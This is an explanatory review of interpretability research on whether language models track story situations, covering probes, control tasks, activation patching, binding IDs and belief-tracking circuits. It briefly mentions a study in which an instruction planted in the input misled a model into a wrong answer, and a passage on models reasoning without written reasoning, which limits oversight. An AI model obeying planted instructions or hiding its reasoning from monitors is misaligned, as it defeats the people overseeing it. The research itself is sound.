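Human authors contradict themselves too. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in the next, and Sclar and colleagues note that the film database IMDb has a section for goofs on each film's page. A contradiction like Doyle's does not show that the writer lacked a situation model, because the writer may have had the fact available and failed to use it at that moment.

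Doyle could also revise a draft, which a model that answers a prompt in one pass cannot do. But the model's whole story stays in its context, so forgetting is a less convincing explanation for its lapses, and its consistency is less impressive.

Sclar and colleagues come closest to directly comparing stories written by models and by people. They had models summarize classic short stories or retell them in a modern setting, then used their best detector to look for plot holes in both the results and the originals. It found over 50% more in the summaries than in the originals, and over 100% more in the retellings. But the originals are published work, which authors and editors had time to correct, and a summary can seem to contain a plot hole because it leaves out an explanation. First drafts by people, written to the same prompts and at the same length, would be a better comparison.

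A writer with a good model of the scene could easily get a character's eye colour wrong, because it rarely affects what happens next. A character walking through a locked door is stronger evidence of a problem, because the lock limits what the character can do. Researchers could stop a model just before such a contradiction and ask whether the door is locked. If the model answers yes but still has the character walk through when the story resumes, it had access to the fact but did not use it in writing. If it answers incorrectly, the problem began earlier.

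## Reading the situation from hidden states

A model that correctly answers a question about a story, such as "Is the door locked?", may have inferred the answer only because it was asked. To find out what the model represents before any question, researchers examine its hidden states as it processes the story. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the story, such as which room a ball is in, from one or more hidden states.

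The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

*p* = softmax(*A* × *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *A* is a matrix with a row of weights for each possible answer, *b* holds one more number for each answer, and *p* is the resulting set of probabilities. Suppose that *h* has just two numbers, 1 and 0.5, and that the possible answers are "garden" and "kitchen". If training has set the garden weights to (2, −1), the kitchen weights to (−1, 2) and *b* to zero, the scores are

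garden: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5

kitchen: −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0

Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, so the probe's answer is the garden. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Researchers fit the probe's weights using stories whose answers they know, then test the probe on new stories. They don't change the language model.

Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself, but even a linear probe can draw simple inferences. In the example of the box that held only a key, suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the text said the box held nothing else, another is 1 if Anna took the key out, and each is otherwise 0. A probe that adds the two numbers and outputs "empty" when the total exceeds 1.5 will always be right, even if the model never combined the two facts.

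A linear probe cannot compute some combinations of facts. Suppose the key starts in the red box, and Ben has two chances to swap the contents of the red and blue boxes. The key ends up in the blue box if he makes exactly one swap, and in the red box otherwise. If the hidden state has only one number for each possible swap, no weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right box in all four cases. A linear probe that succeeded here would be better evidence that the model had computed the key's location.

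### Control tasks and baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training did not involve these tags, so a probe could predict them correctly only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

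| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the neural network probe could have achieved its score largely by memorizing words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

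*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control score can depend on the hidden states as well as the probe. If hidden states identify each word clearly, they make any labelling of words easier to learn, even a random one. The paper used a language model with a trained prompt as its own probe. This probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it one of the less selective probes, although other tests suggested that it learned very little of the task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who has the hidden states, with the effort of learning the probe included in the count.

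Later studies design their controls around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing how early a state came. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than probes trained on the shuffled ones, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes on stories could use a similar shortcut, because objects whose location has not yet been given are more common near the beginning of a story.

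*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied controls to tasks in which the correct answer changes at each step, including one based on rearrangements of three objects. The control probes had to learn a whole series of answers taken from a different sequence. On the rearrangement task, they scored about 18%, no better than guessing from the position in the sequence, while the real probe scored 94% on a transformer.

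These controls can catch a probe that memorizes labels, but they would miss the probe that adds up two facts about the box. That probe would fail on random labels, so it would look highly selective even though it calculates the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Researchers also need a baseline that gives the probe the words but not the results of any tracking by the language model. They can get one from a network with random weights, or from a model's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer.

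### Beakers and locked doors

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) began this line of work on situations. Li, Nye and Andreas probed BART and T5, two transformers in which an encoder reads the whole input before a decoder writes the output. Each position in an encoder can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so the hidden states for a word in the first sentence can depend on words in the last. This is impossible in models such as GPT or Llama.

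One of the two datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions written by people. For example, if the first beaker has 1 unit of green liquid and the third has 3 units of red, pouring the third into the first and mixing leaves the first with 4 units of brown and the third empty. The other dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures with rooms, keys, chests and doors. Some facts in a game remain unknown because the player has not explored the whole house.

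Li and colleagues trained the models to predict the next instruction or the next move and response, then froze them. To find the contents of a beaker, they averaged the hidden states for the words that introduced it at the start of the text. They also ran descriptions such as "the first beaker has 4 brown" through the same encoder. A linear probe transformed the averaged hidden states and selected the description whose encoding best matched the result. In TextWorld, a similar probe classified each fact as true, false or unknown.

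| Method | Beakers fully correct | TextWorld objects or pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on a transformer with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Give the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The probes were less accurate at predicting every fact in a situation correctly. With T5, they did this in 14.3% of cases for Alchemy and 53.8% for TextWorld.

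Most of what the probes detected came from ordinary pretraining rather than the extra training on these datasets. The probe on T5 without the extra training got 74.1% of beakers right and scored 94.3% in TextWorld. Probes on models trained only on the two datasets reached at most 62.8% and 81.2%.

In Alchemy, information about a beaker was mostly in the words that first described it, especially the word for its colour. Probes on the descriptions of other beakers did hardly better than always guessing the most common final state. Information was more widely spread in TextWorld. When Li and colleagues probed mentions of one object for facts about another, such as using the words "old key" to predict whether a chest was open, probe accuracy with T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The last mention of an object was somewhat more informative than the first.

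Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states. They used two texts that began with the same description of the beakers, but the first beaker was then emptied in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the run on the first text, they replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from the other run. The decoder now had hidden states that corresponded to no real text. If these represented the contents of the beakers, the next instruction should treat both beakers as empty. T5's instructions were compatible with this 75.4% of the time after the edit, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original runs. BART's were compatible 57.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

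### When nothing has happened to the beaker

The weak point of the Alchemy result is that the table's no-change rule, which ignores every instruction, scores within 13 percentage points of the probes. Kim and Schuster, who designed their boxes task in response to this problem, reanalysed the data by separating the easy cases from the hard ones. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid was now empty, which a probe could learn from an instruction to drain it without knowing what it had held. The probe got 86.8% of the cases in these two easy groups right. On the remaining 12.4%, where the answer depended on both the opening and the later instructions, its accuracy was 3.1%.

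This leaves little of the original evidence that the models tracked changes to the beakers, but it does not show that BART and T5 were incapable of doing so. To count as correct, the probe had to get the exact amount and colour, which could require arithmetic and knowing that red and green make brown. A model might have represented that a beaker was fuller than before and still failed this test. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the problem was the test or the models.

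The TextWorld result holds up a little better. Some facts never varied from game to game, and in Kim and Schuster's analysis, always giving the most common answer from the training data scored 88.5%, while the best probe scored 96.9%. The gap of about 8 points could come from the model tracking the state of the game, though a probe could also gain some of those points from sentences that describe a single action, such as "You close the chest".

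Kim and Schuster also object to the editing experiment, because the copied description always came from a text in which someone drained that beaker. The hidden states may therefore have carried only a mark for "drained", not the amount left after subtraction. The experiment still shows that the decoder used whatever information the states carried, which a probe cannot show. A stricter version would remove two of a beaker's three units and check whether the model avoids draining two more, which would require more than a mark for "drained".

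### Who has which property

A representation of a situation also has to connect properties with the right people. In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt introduced propositional probes to detect these connections. Given "Anna is a baker. Ben is a pilot", a propositional probe identifies the names and jobs in the hidden states, then uses a measure of similarity to match names with jobs. It outputs a set of propositions, such as WORKS-AS(Anna, baker). Because the probe identifies names and jobs separately before matching them, researchers do not need to train a new probe for every combination of a person and a job.

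Feng and colleagues tested these probes in cases where, for example, an instruction planted in the text or a gender stereotype about jobs misled the model into a wrong answer. The decoded propositions often still matched the text when the answer did not. In those cases the model did not use what it represented, so it would fail the last of the five criteria for a situation model.

But the text states directly that Anna is a baker, so a textbase with the right links would produce the same propositions. These probes are good evidence of binding. To be evidence of a situation model, they would have to use a story in which, for instance, Anna and Ben swap jobs and the text doesn't restate who does what.

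### Where is the football?

A newer study deals with changes that the text leaves unstated. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories from bAbI, an older collection of computer-generated test stories. Each one describes four people who walk between six rooms, pick up objects and put them down. One of Liu's examples is about Mary and a football. Written out in full, with a final room added, it runs like this:

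| Event | Mary's location | Who holds the football | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen | Kitchen | Nobody | Unknown |
| Mary picks up the football | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
| Mary goes to the garden | Garden | Mary | Garden |
| Mary puts the football down | Garden | Nobody | Garden |
| Mary goes to the office | Office | Nobody | Garden |

The football moves to the garden in the third event, although the sentence describing that event does not mention the football. In the fifth, Mary moves again and the football stays behind. No sentence states which room the football is in.

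Liu ran such stories through Qwen 2.5 7B and recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence, from a layer halfway through the model. A linear probe trained to read the three objects' locations directly from each hidden state was right 42.0% of the time. It got at least one location wrong in every one of the 1,200 test stories.

The better decoders split the problem in two. They predict where each person is and who holds each object, and then apply a fixed rule:

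football's location = its holder's location, if someone holds it

football's location = its previous location, if nobody does

Training gives these decoders the correct locations of people and the correct holders of objects, but never the correct location of an object. The decoders differ in how they connect one sentence with the next.

| Decoder | Correct object locations | Stories without an error |
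|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, straight to object locations | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Small neural network on each sentence separately, then the rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, with fixed preferences about how states change | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, with preferences that also depend on the current sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |

The two lower rows use a conditional random field, a standard way to predict a sequence of states in which each depends on the one before. Apart from a term for the starting state, it scores a series of locations *y* for Mary by adding up

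*u*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + *A*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + *B*ₜ(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

over all the sentences. The first term measures how well a location fits the hidden state at the end of sentence *t*. The second is a fixed score for moving from one location to another or staying put. This *A* has nothing to do with the weights of a linear probe. The third term also scores such a change, but depends on the current hidden state.

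The third term accounts for most of the improvement. People usually stay where they are from one sentence to the next, and *A* can capture that tendency but is the same for every sentence. *B* lets the decoder keep Mary in the garden after a sentence about someone else and move her after a sentence in which she walks to the office. The decoder's accuracy on people's locations was 98.7%, compared with 50.9% for the network that treated each sentence separately. Its accuracy on who held each object was 99.4%, compared with 74.6%.

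The decoder reached 98.1% by finding the best series of states for the whole story, so later sentences could help correct earlier predictions. This contributed very little, since the decoder still reached 97.3% when Liu allowed it to use only the sentences up to the current one. The result also held for three smaller Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, with scores between 97.2% and 98.7%.

### Who does the integrating

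The 98.1% result is not strong evidence that Qwen keeps track of the football, because the decoder does the tracking itself. It carries Mary's location from one sentence to the next and moves the football along with her, so each hidden state only has to encode who has just done what.

Liu's most informative result comes from a control described among the study's limitations, in which the decoder received only the current sentence's input embeddings instead of Qwen's hidden states. These embeddings represent only the words in that sentence, so they cannot contain any tracking of the story by Qwen. The decoder still scored 98.5%, no worse than with the hidden states. It can therefore do all the integrating itself, so its success with hidden states does not show that Qwen does any. Liu accepts that accurate decoding does not prove that a model maintains the situation internally.

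One explanation for the simple probes' poor performance is that Qwen encodes each sentence's event but keeps no running record of where everything is. This fits the embedding control and work on the boxes task by Tang and colleagues, who conclude that models gather the relevant facts once the question is clear, rather than building up a state of the world as they read. On this view, the hidden state after "Mary goes to the garden" mainly represents that event, and Qwen can look up who has the football if a question requires it.

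The information might instead be somewhere other than the end of each sentence, since copying it to every full stop would do little to help predict what comes next, as with the stories about the vegetarian. Li and colleagues found that information about a beaker was concentrated in the words that described it. The football's location is unlikely to be found this way, because Qwen processes text from left to right. Its hidden states for "football" in the second sentence are fixed before it reaches the sentence where Mary goes to the garden. They can represent at most that Mary has the football, and the model would have to combine this with her later movements.

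Perhaps Qwen represents the situation in a form the probe did not look for. The probe could only answer with a room, but the model might represent the football as being with Mary, wherever she is. People may do something similar, and work out which room the ball is in only if asked. Similarly, the first probes for the Othello board looked for black and white discs, but the model represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Liu's probes for who held each object did better than those for people's locations, which fits this idea. But each object is held by nobody for much of a story, so a probe can often be right by guessing "nobody".

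A more powerful decoder cannot settle whether the hidden states represent the situation. Liu also used networks that read all the hidden states in a story in both directions. One of these predicted people and holders separately at each sentence, without a conditional random field, and reached 99.6% after applying the rule. The network had access to the hidden states from every sentence, so it could reconstruct the story by itself.

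Repeating the embedding control with the simple probes would be more useful. If a linear probe on embeddings also scored about 42%, the hidden states would have added nothing that it could use. If it scored much lower, Qwen must have carried information from earlier sentences into the current one. Researchers could also probe each layer at the last token of "Where is the football?" If a probe succeeded there, Qwen could have either tracked the football all along or worked out its location when asked. Failure at every token and layer would make it less likely that Qwen had any usable record.

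The stories also need to vary. Liu's stories have a small vocabulary and follow simple rules, and bAbI may have been in Qwen's training data. A better set would include pairs of stories that end with the same sentence but leave the football in different rooms. A decoder given only the last sentence could not do better than chance on these pairs.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

A probe can give only the answers that researchers trained it to choose between. A probe for rooms, for example, will not detect Mary's worry that John will steal the football. Newer methods use a language model to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences.

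*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) gets a model to describe its own hidden states in words, without any training. It takes a hidden state from the model's run on a text, then runs the same model on a prompt that contains placeholder tokens followed by a request to summarize the message. At an early layer of this second run, it replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the one from the first run, and the model summarizes that state as though it were the message.

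Part of the summary may come from the model's habit of continuing whatever it has begun to write. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hidden state that produces a sentence about Mount Everest being a popular tourist attraction. The hidden state might represent only the mountain. For each word of the summary, they therefore calculate a relevancy score:

relevancy = *p*(word with the hidden state inserted) − *p*(word without it)

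Both probabilities take the preceding words of the summary as given. If "tourist" is just as likely to follow "Mount Everest is a popular" without the hidden state as with it, the word's relevancy is close to zero.

The TextWorld test of the method used Llama 2 70B Chat. The inserted hidden state came from the last mention of an object, and the model had to choose between two possible states of that object, such as open and closed. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, and did better with hidden states from later layers. This is about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The result is modest, since guessing would give about 50%. It also has the same weakness as the earlier TextWorld results, because guessing that a chest is in its usual state can raise accuracy.

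Text-producing methods make it even harder to tell whether a hidden state already combines the facts or the model describing it combines them. Suppose a hidden state represents only that Mary has the football and that she went to the garden. The model describing it may infer that the football moved with Mary and write that the football is in the garden. The relevancy score would not reveal that this inference happened during the description, because "garden" would still depend on the inserted hidden state.

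*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Leaving something important out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards descriptions that carry the information in the hidden state. The researchers applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The descriptions could include facts that the context only implied, such as a user's occupation.

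However, this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people. The two copies could in principle learn to use phrases that help with reconstruction but mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their case studies with other methods. Tracking a football that changes hands several times would also be a harder test than identifying a user's occupation, a stable fact that a model can infer once and keep.

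A less elaborate tool is the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out words for the concepts a model represents. Researchers at Anthropic obtain each map by averaging over many text positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar hidden states and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. If the lens produces "Mary", "football" and "garden" for a story, however, we cannot tell from those words whether Mary, the football or both are in the garden.

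Interest in these methods is growing partly because researchers can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect hidden states directly. For now, descriptions of hidden states are more useful for suggesting what a model might represent than for proving it.

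A suggestion of this kind is easy to check for situation models. John is wearing his sweatshirt at the lake in only one of the two versions of the story. Researchers could translate hidden states from both versions into descriptions, then have someone read them without knowing which version each came from. If the descriptions reliably placed the sweatshirt at the lake in the right version, the hidden states must carry at least enough information to tell the two situations apart. To find out whether the model had already inferred where the sweatshirt was, and whether it uses that information in its answers, researchers would have to change the hidden states and see what the model writes.

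## Causal interventions on how facts are bound to entities

Researchers usually change a hidden state by replacing it with one from a run on a different text. This method, activation patching, works best with two texts that differ in as little as possible. In the first sentence below "he" is Paul, and in the second it is George:

- Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't successful.
- Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't available.

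Suppose a researcher hides the pronoun, asks a model like BERT to fill the gap, and wants to test whether even the comma carries information about who failed. It might, because hidden states in such a model can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

1. Run the model on the first sentence. It gives "Paul" a probability of 0.6 and "George" 0.2.
2. Run it on the second sentence and save the comma's hidden state at, say, layer 8.
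3. Run it on the first sentence again, but put the saved hidden state in place of the comma's own at layer 8. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Read off the new probabilities, here 0.3 for "Paul" and 0.6 for "George".

The effect of the patch is the odds of the right answer before it, divided by the odds after it:

*E* = (0.6 / 0.2) ÷ (0.3 / 0.6) = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6

If the patch changed nothing, *E* would be 1. A value below 1 would mean that the comma's original hidden state had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

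A probe might also detect at the comma that the sentence is about Paul's failure, but it would do so even if no later layer used the information. The patch can change the answer only if a later layer responds to the activations at the comma. A patch with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information at several tokens, and replacing one copy leaves the others in place.

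Patching also shows only where the difference between two texts affects the model's output. The researcher's choice of texts determines what that difference represents, so most of the work goes into designing the pairs.

### Looking for situation models in Winograd sentences

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used sentences like the ones about Paul, which are called Winograd sentences after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Changing a word or phrase changes whom the pronoun refers to, and grammar doesn't show which person it is. The reader has to know that a caller can fail and that the person they call can be unavailable.

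Yamakoshi and colleagues prepared 200 pairs, each in four conditions:

| Condition | First version | Second version | What identifies the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but (blank) wasn't successful | … wasn't available | Knowledge about calls |
| Context and syntax | They tried to call George but (blank) weren't successful | … wasn't available | Either cue |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but (blank) weren't (blank) | … wasn't (blank) | The verb |
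| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but (blank) wasn't accessible | … wasn't available | Same person in both |

The best open model tested was the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT from 2020. It preferred the right person in both sentences of only 31.5% of the context pairs, while people scored 94.1%. The change of wording moved ALBERT's preference in the right direction in 81.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a model unaffected by the wording. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 51.0%, or 67.3% with written reasoning. The main patching results cover only pairs that ALBERT got right in both the context and the syntax-only conditions. Judging by the reported statistics, there were 58 of these.

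In the context condition, patching "successful" itself had a large effect in the early layers, where it is almost the same as changing the word. This effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Patches also had an effect at the hidden pronoun from layer 6, at other words and punctuation from layer 7, and at the two names from layer 9. In the syntax-only condition, the information took a more direct route from the verb to the pronoun. From about layer 7, patches at the pronoun had the largest effect, and other tokens mattered much less. Patching between synonyms had no significant effect.

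Yamakoshi and colleagues also patched single attention heads. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so they could follow one head through the whole model. Of its 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer. Some moved information from "successful" to seemingly neutral tokens such as a comma, others moved it to the two names, and in the last layer one head attended from the pronoun to one of the names. Some of these heads also mattered in the syntax-only condition, but often in different layers, so the pathways in the two conditions were partly separate.

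This shows that ALBERT processes the two cues differently. It is weaker evidence that one pathway builds a situation model, because the cues differ in other ways. "Weren't" stands next to the pronoun and its plural form matches a plural pronoun, while "successful" is further away and has no such match with "he". The syntax-only sentences also leave out a word that the context sentences contain. A model that represented only the text might also process cues this different through separate pathways.

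A better control would use a cue of the same kind in the same place, but with the answer stated in the text. For example, Paul wears a hat and George wears a scarf, and then "he" loses either the hat or the scarf, so a textbase is enough to identify him. If ALBERT used the same heads for this as for the phone call, those heads would probably be matching words with earlier statements about people. If it used different heads, the case for a situation model would be stronger.

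The synonym condition shows that a patch does not disturb the model merely because it comes from another sentence. But "accessible" and "available" appear in similar contexts, so this condition cannot rule out word associations. Yamakoshi and colleagues tested for these separately by checking which candidate's input embedding was more similar to that of the deciding word. This method picked the right candidate in both sentences for only 9 or 10 of the 63 context pairs that ALBERT solved, depending on the measure. The result excludes a crude shortcut based on embedding similarity, but ALBERT could still be using a schema for phone calls in which callers succeed or fail and the people they call are available or not. Yamakoshi and colleagues leave open whether they found a genuine situation model, and add that an extremely minimal one may be enough to interpret a pronoun.

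### Tags for what belongs together

Later studies took up the narrower problem of binding and got clearer answers. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used short texts in which, for instance, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France and know that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

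Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag to each hidden state, and that words which belong together get matching tags:

*h*(Alice) = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁, *h*(France) = *g*(France) + *c*₁

*h*(Bob) = *f*(Bob) + *b*₂, *h*(Thailand) = *g*(Thailand) + *c*₂

Here *f* and *g* represent the person and the country. The tags *b*₁ and *c*₁ match, as do *b*₂ and *c*₂. Feng and Steinhardt call these tags binding IDs. To answer the question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

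If the tags exist, researchers should be able to swap them without changing the people or the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated *c*₂ − *c*₁ by averaging the difference between the hidden states for the second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the hidden state for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. They did the same with the people. The table gives LLaMA 30B's accuracy, scored against the original text.

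| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Swapping one set of tags pairs Alice with Bob's country, and swapping the other set as well restores the original pairs. If the first swap had just damaged the hidden states, the second should not have repaired them. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

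Tags taken from other tasks also work, though less well, so the tags do not seem to mean "lives in". In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from the same task or from other tasks. The model answered 88% of questions correctly with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model connected the facts in another way.

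Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested whether attention compares the tags. In Gemma 2 9B, they shifted the tag in the query vectors of certain heads, which made those heads attend mainly to a different box and its object in 47% of cases. If attention compares the tags, shifting the tag in the keys as well should restore the original match. Doing so reduced the figure to 12%, compared with 6% for a random shift. The pattern differed in Llama models, where most of the information was in the keys.

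### Four steps to find the apple

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how the first Llama 7B looks up a fact. They adapted the boxes task from Kim and Schuster but left out all the changes, so that the text only stated which object was in each of seven boxes. If the apple is in Box F, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps:

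1. Where the text first mentions Box F, some heads gather information about that clause.
2. At "F" in the question, other heads attend to the first mention and pick up the clause's position in the list.
3. At the final word, "the", a third group receives this position.
4. A fourth group uses the position to attend to "apple" and fetches the word.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. The model still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as with all its heads intact. When they kept random sets of the same number of heads instead, it scored about zero. A score of 66% is poor for a task in which nothing moves, though chance is only 14%.

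The evidence that the circuit passes on a position rather than a word comes from patching experiments. In one example, the first text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, and asks about Box X. The second puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. Prakash and colleagues patched heads from the second run into the first. A patched head would make the model answer "computer" if it carried the object, or "cross", the third object in the first text, if it carried the position. About 70% of the heads in the second and third steps carried the position.

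Two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic scored 82%, and 72% or 73% with only the same 72 heads. Copying the output of the fetching heads from these versions into the original raised its accuracy to theirs. The extra training had mostly improved an existing mechanism, which might also partly explain why training on code helps with the boxes task.

These results are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the hidden states to other positions hardly changed the answers. In these results, "position" means order, such as third in the list. The model stores this order in the hidden state as it reads and can use it later, wherever the hidden state is.

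### Carla's coffee, token by token

Stories about what characters believe involve a longer chain of these marks. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied stories such as one where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing, asks what Carla believes the cup contains, and ends with "Answer:".

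Prakash and colleagues describe the mechanism as a series of lookbacks. In each, an earlier token holds a piece of information (the payload) and an address, and a later token holds a pointer that matches the address. In attention, the pointer produces the query, the address produces the key, and the value carries the payload. The table shows how Llama 3 70B processes the story.

| Token | What the hidden state holds | Layers |
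|---|---|---|
| "Carla" and "cup" in the story | Marks for the second character and the second container | 20–34 |
| "coffee" | Copies of both marks, as an address, and a mark for the second drink | 33–38 |
| "Carla" and "cup" in the question | The same two marks, which pass to the final colon as a pointer | By 34 |
| Final colon | The mark for the second drink, fetched from "coffee" | 34–52 |
| Final colon | The word "coffee", fetched from the same token | From 56 |

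So the model attends back to "coffee" twice. It first retrieves only a mark that means roughly "the second drink", then uses this mark to retrieve the word.

The evidence for this detour is an unusual wrong answer. In a second story, Carla's sentence comes first and she fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues patched the activation at the final colon from this story into the original one. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the colon already held the answer. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original, as tea is in the second. At those layers, the colon must have held something like "the first drink".

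In another set of stories, a sentence states whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can see what Carla does, the model should answer that he believes the cup contains coffee. Patching the activations for this sentence between layers 10 and 23, from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, changes the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". From about layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens has the same effect. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model uses the sentence to retrieve the mark of the character Bob can see, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

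These stories require less than the false-belief task does. Each character fills one container once, so nobody has an outdated belief like David's after Marta moves the wine. To answer the question about Carla, the model only has to find the clause that mentions both her and the cup. The question about what Bob has seen is more interesting because no sentence states that he knows about the coffee, but the prompt's instructions include the rule that characters form beliefs about actions they can observe.

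### Longer lists

With two characters, "first" and "second" are enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that order marks become unreliable in the middle. They designed pairs of texts in which each possible mechanism leads to a different answer. In a short example, the original text and the one that supplies the patch are:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
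- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The patch goes into the final token, just before the model retrieves the answer.

| If the patch carries | The model looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position | The second item in the list | Jam |
| The name in the question (lexical) | Whatever Ann loves | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer's own token (reflexive) | "Pie" | Pie |
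| Nothing relevant | Whatever Tim loves | Tea |

These models need something like the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?", even though it seems redundant. The hidden state for "Tim" cannot contain what comes after it, so another part of the model has to find a pointer to "Tim" first. To check that the patch carried a pointer and not just the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched from a text in which Ann loves cod, which the original text doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they applied the same patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

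In Gemma 2 2B, position decided the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were near the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score of the item at position *i*:

score(*i*) = *w* × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *l*(*i*) + *r*(*i*)

*N* is a bell curve around the position *p* that the patch indicates, narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The term *l* adds weight to the item that the lexical mechanism picks out, and *r* adds weight to the one that the reflexive mechanism picks out. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means identical. A rule based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

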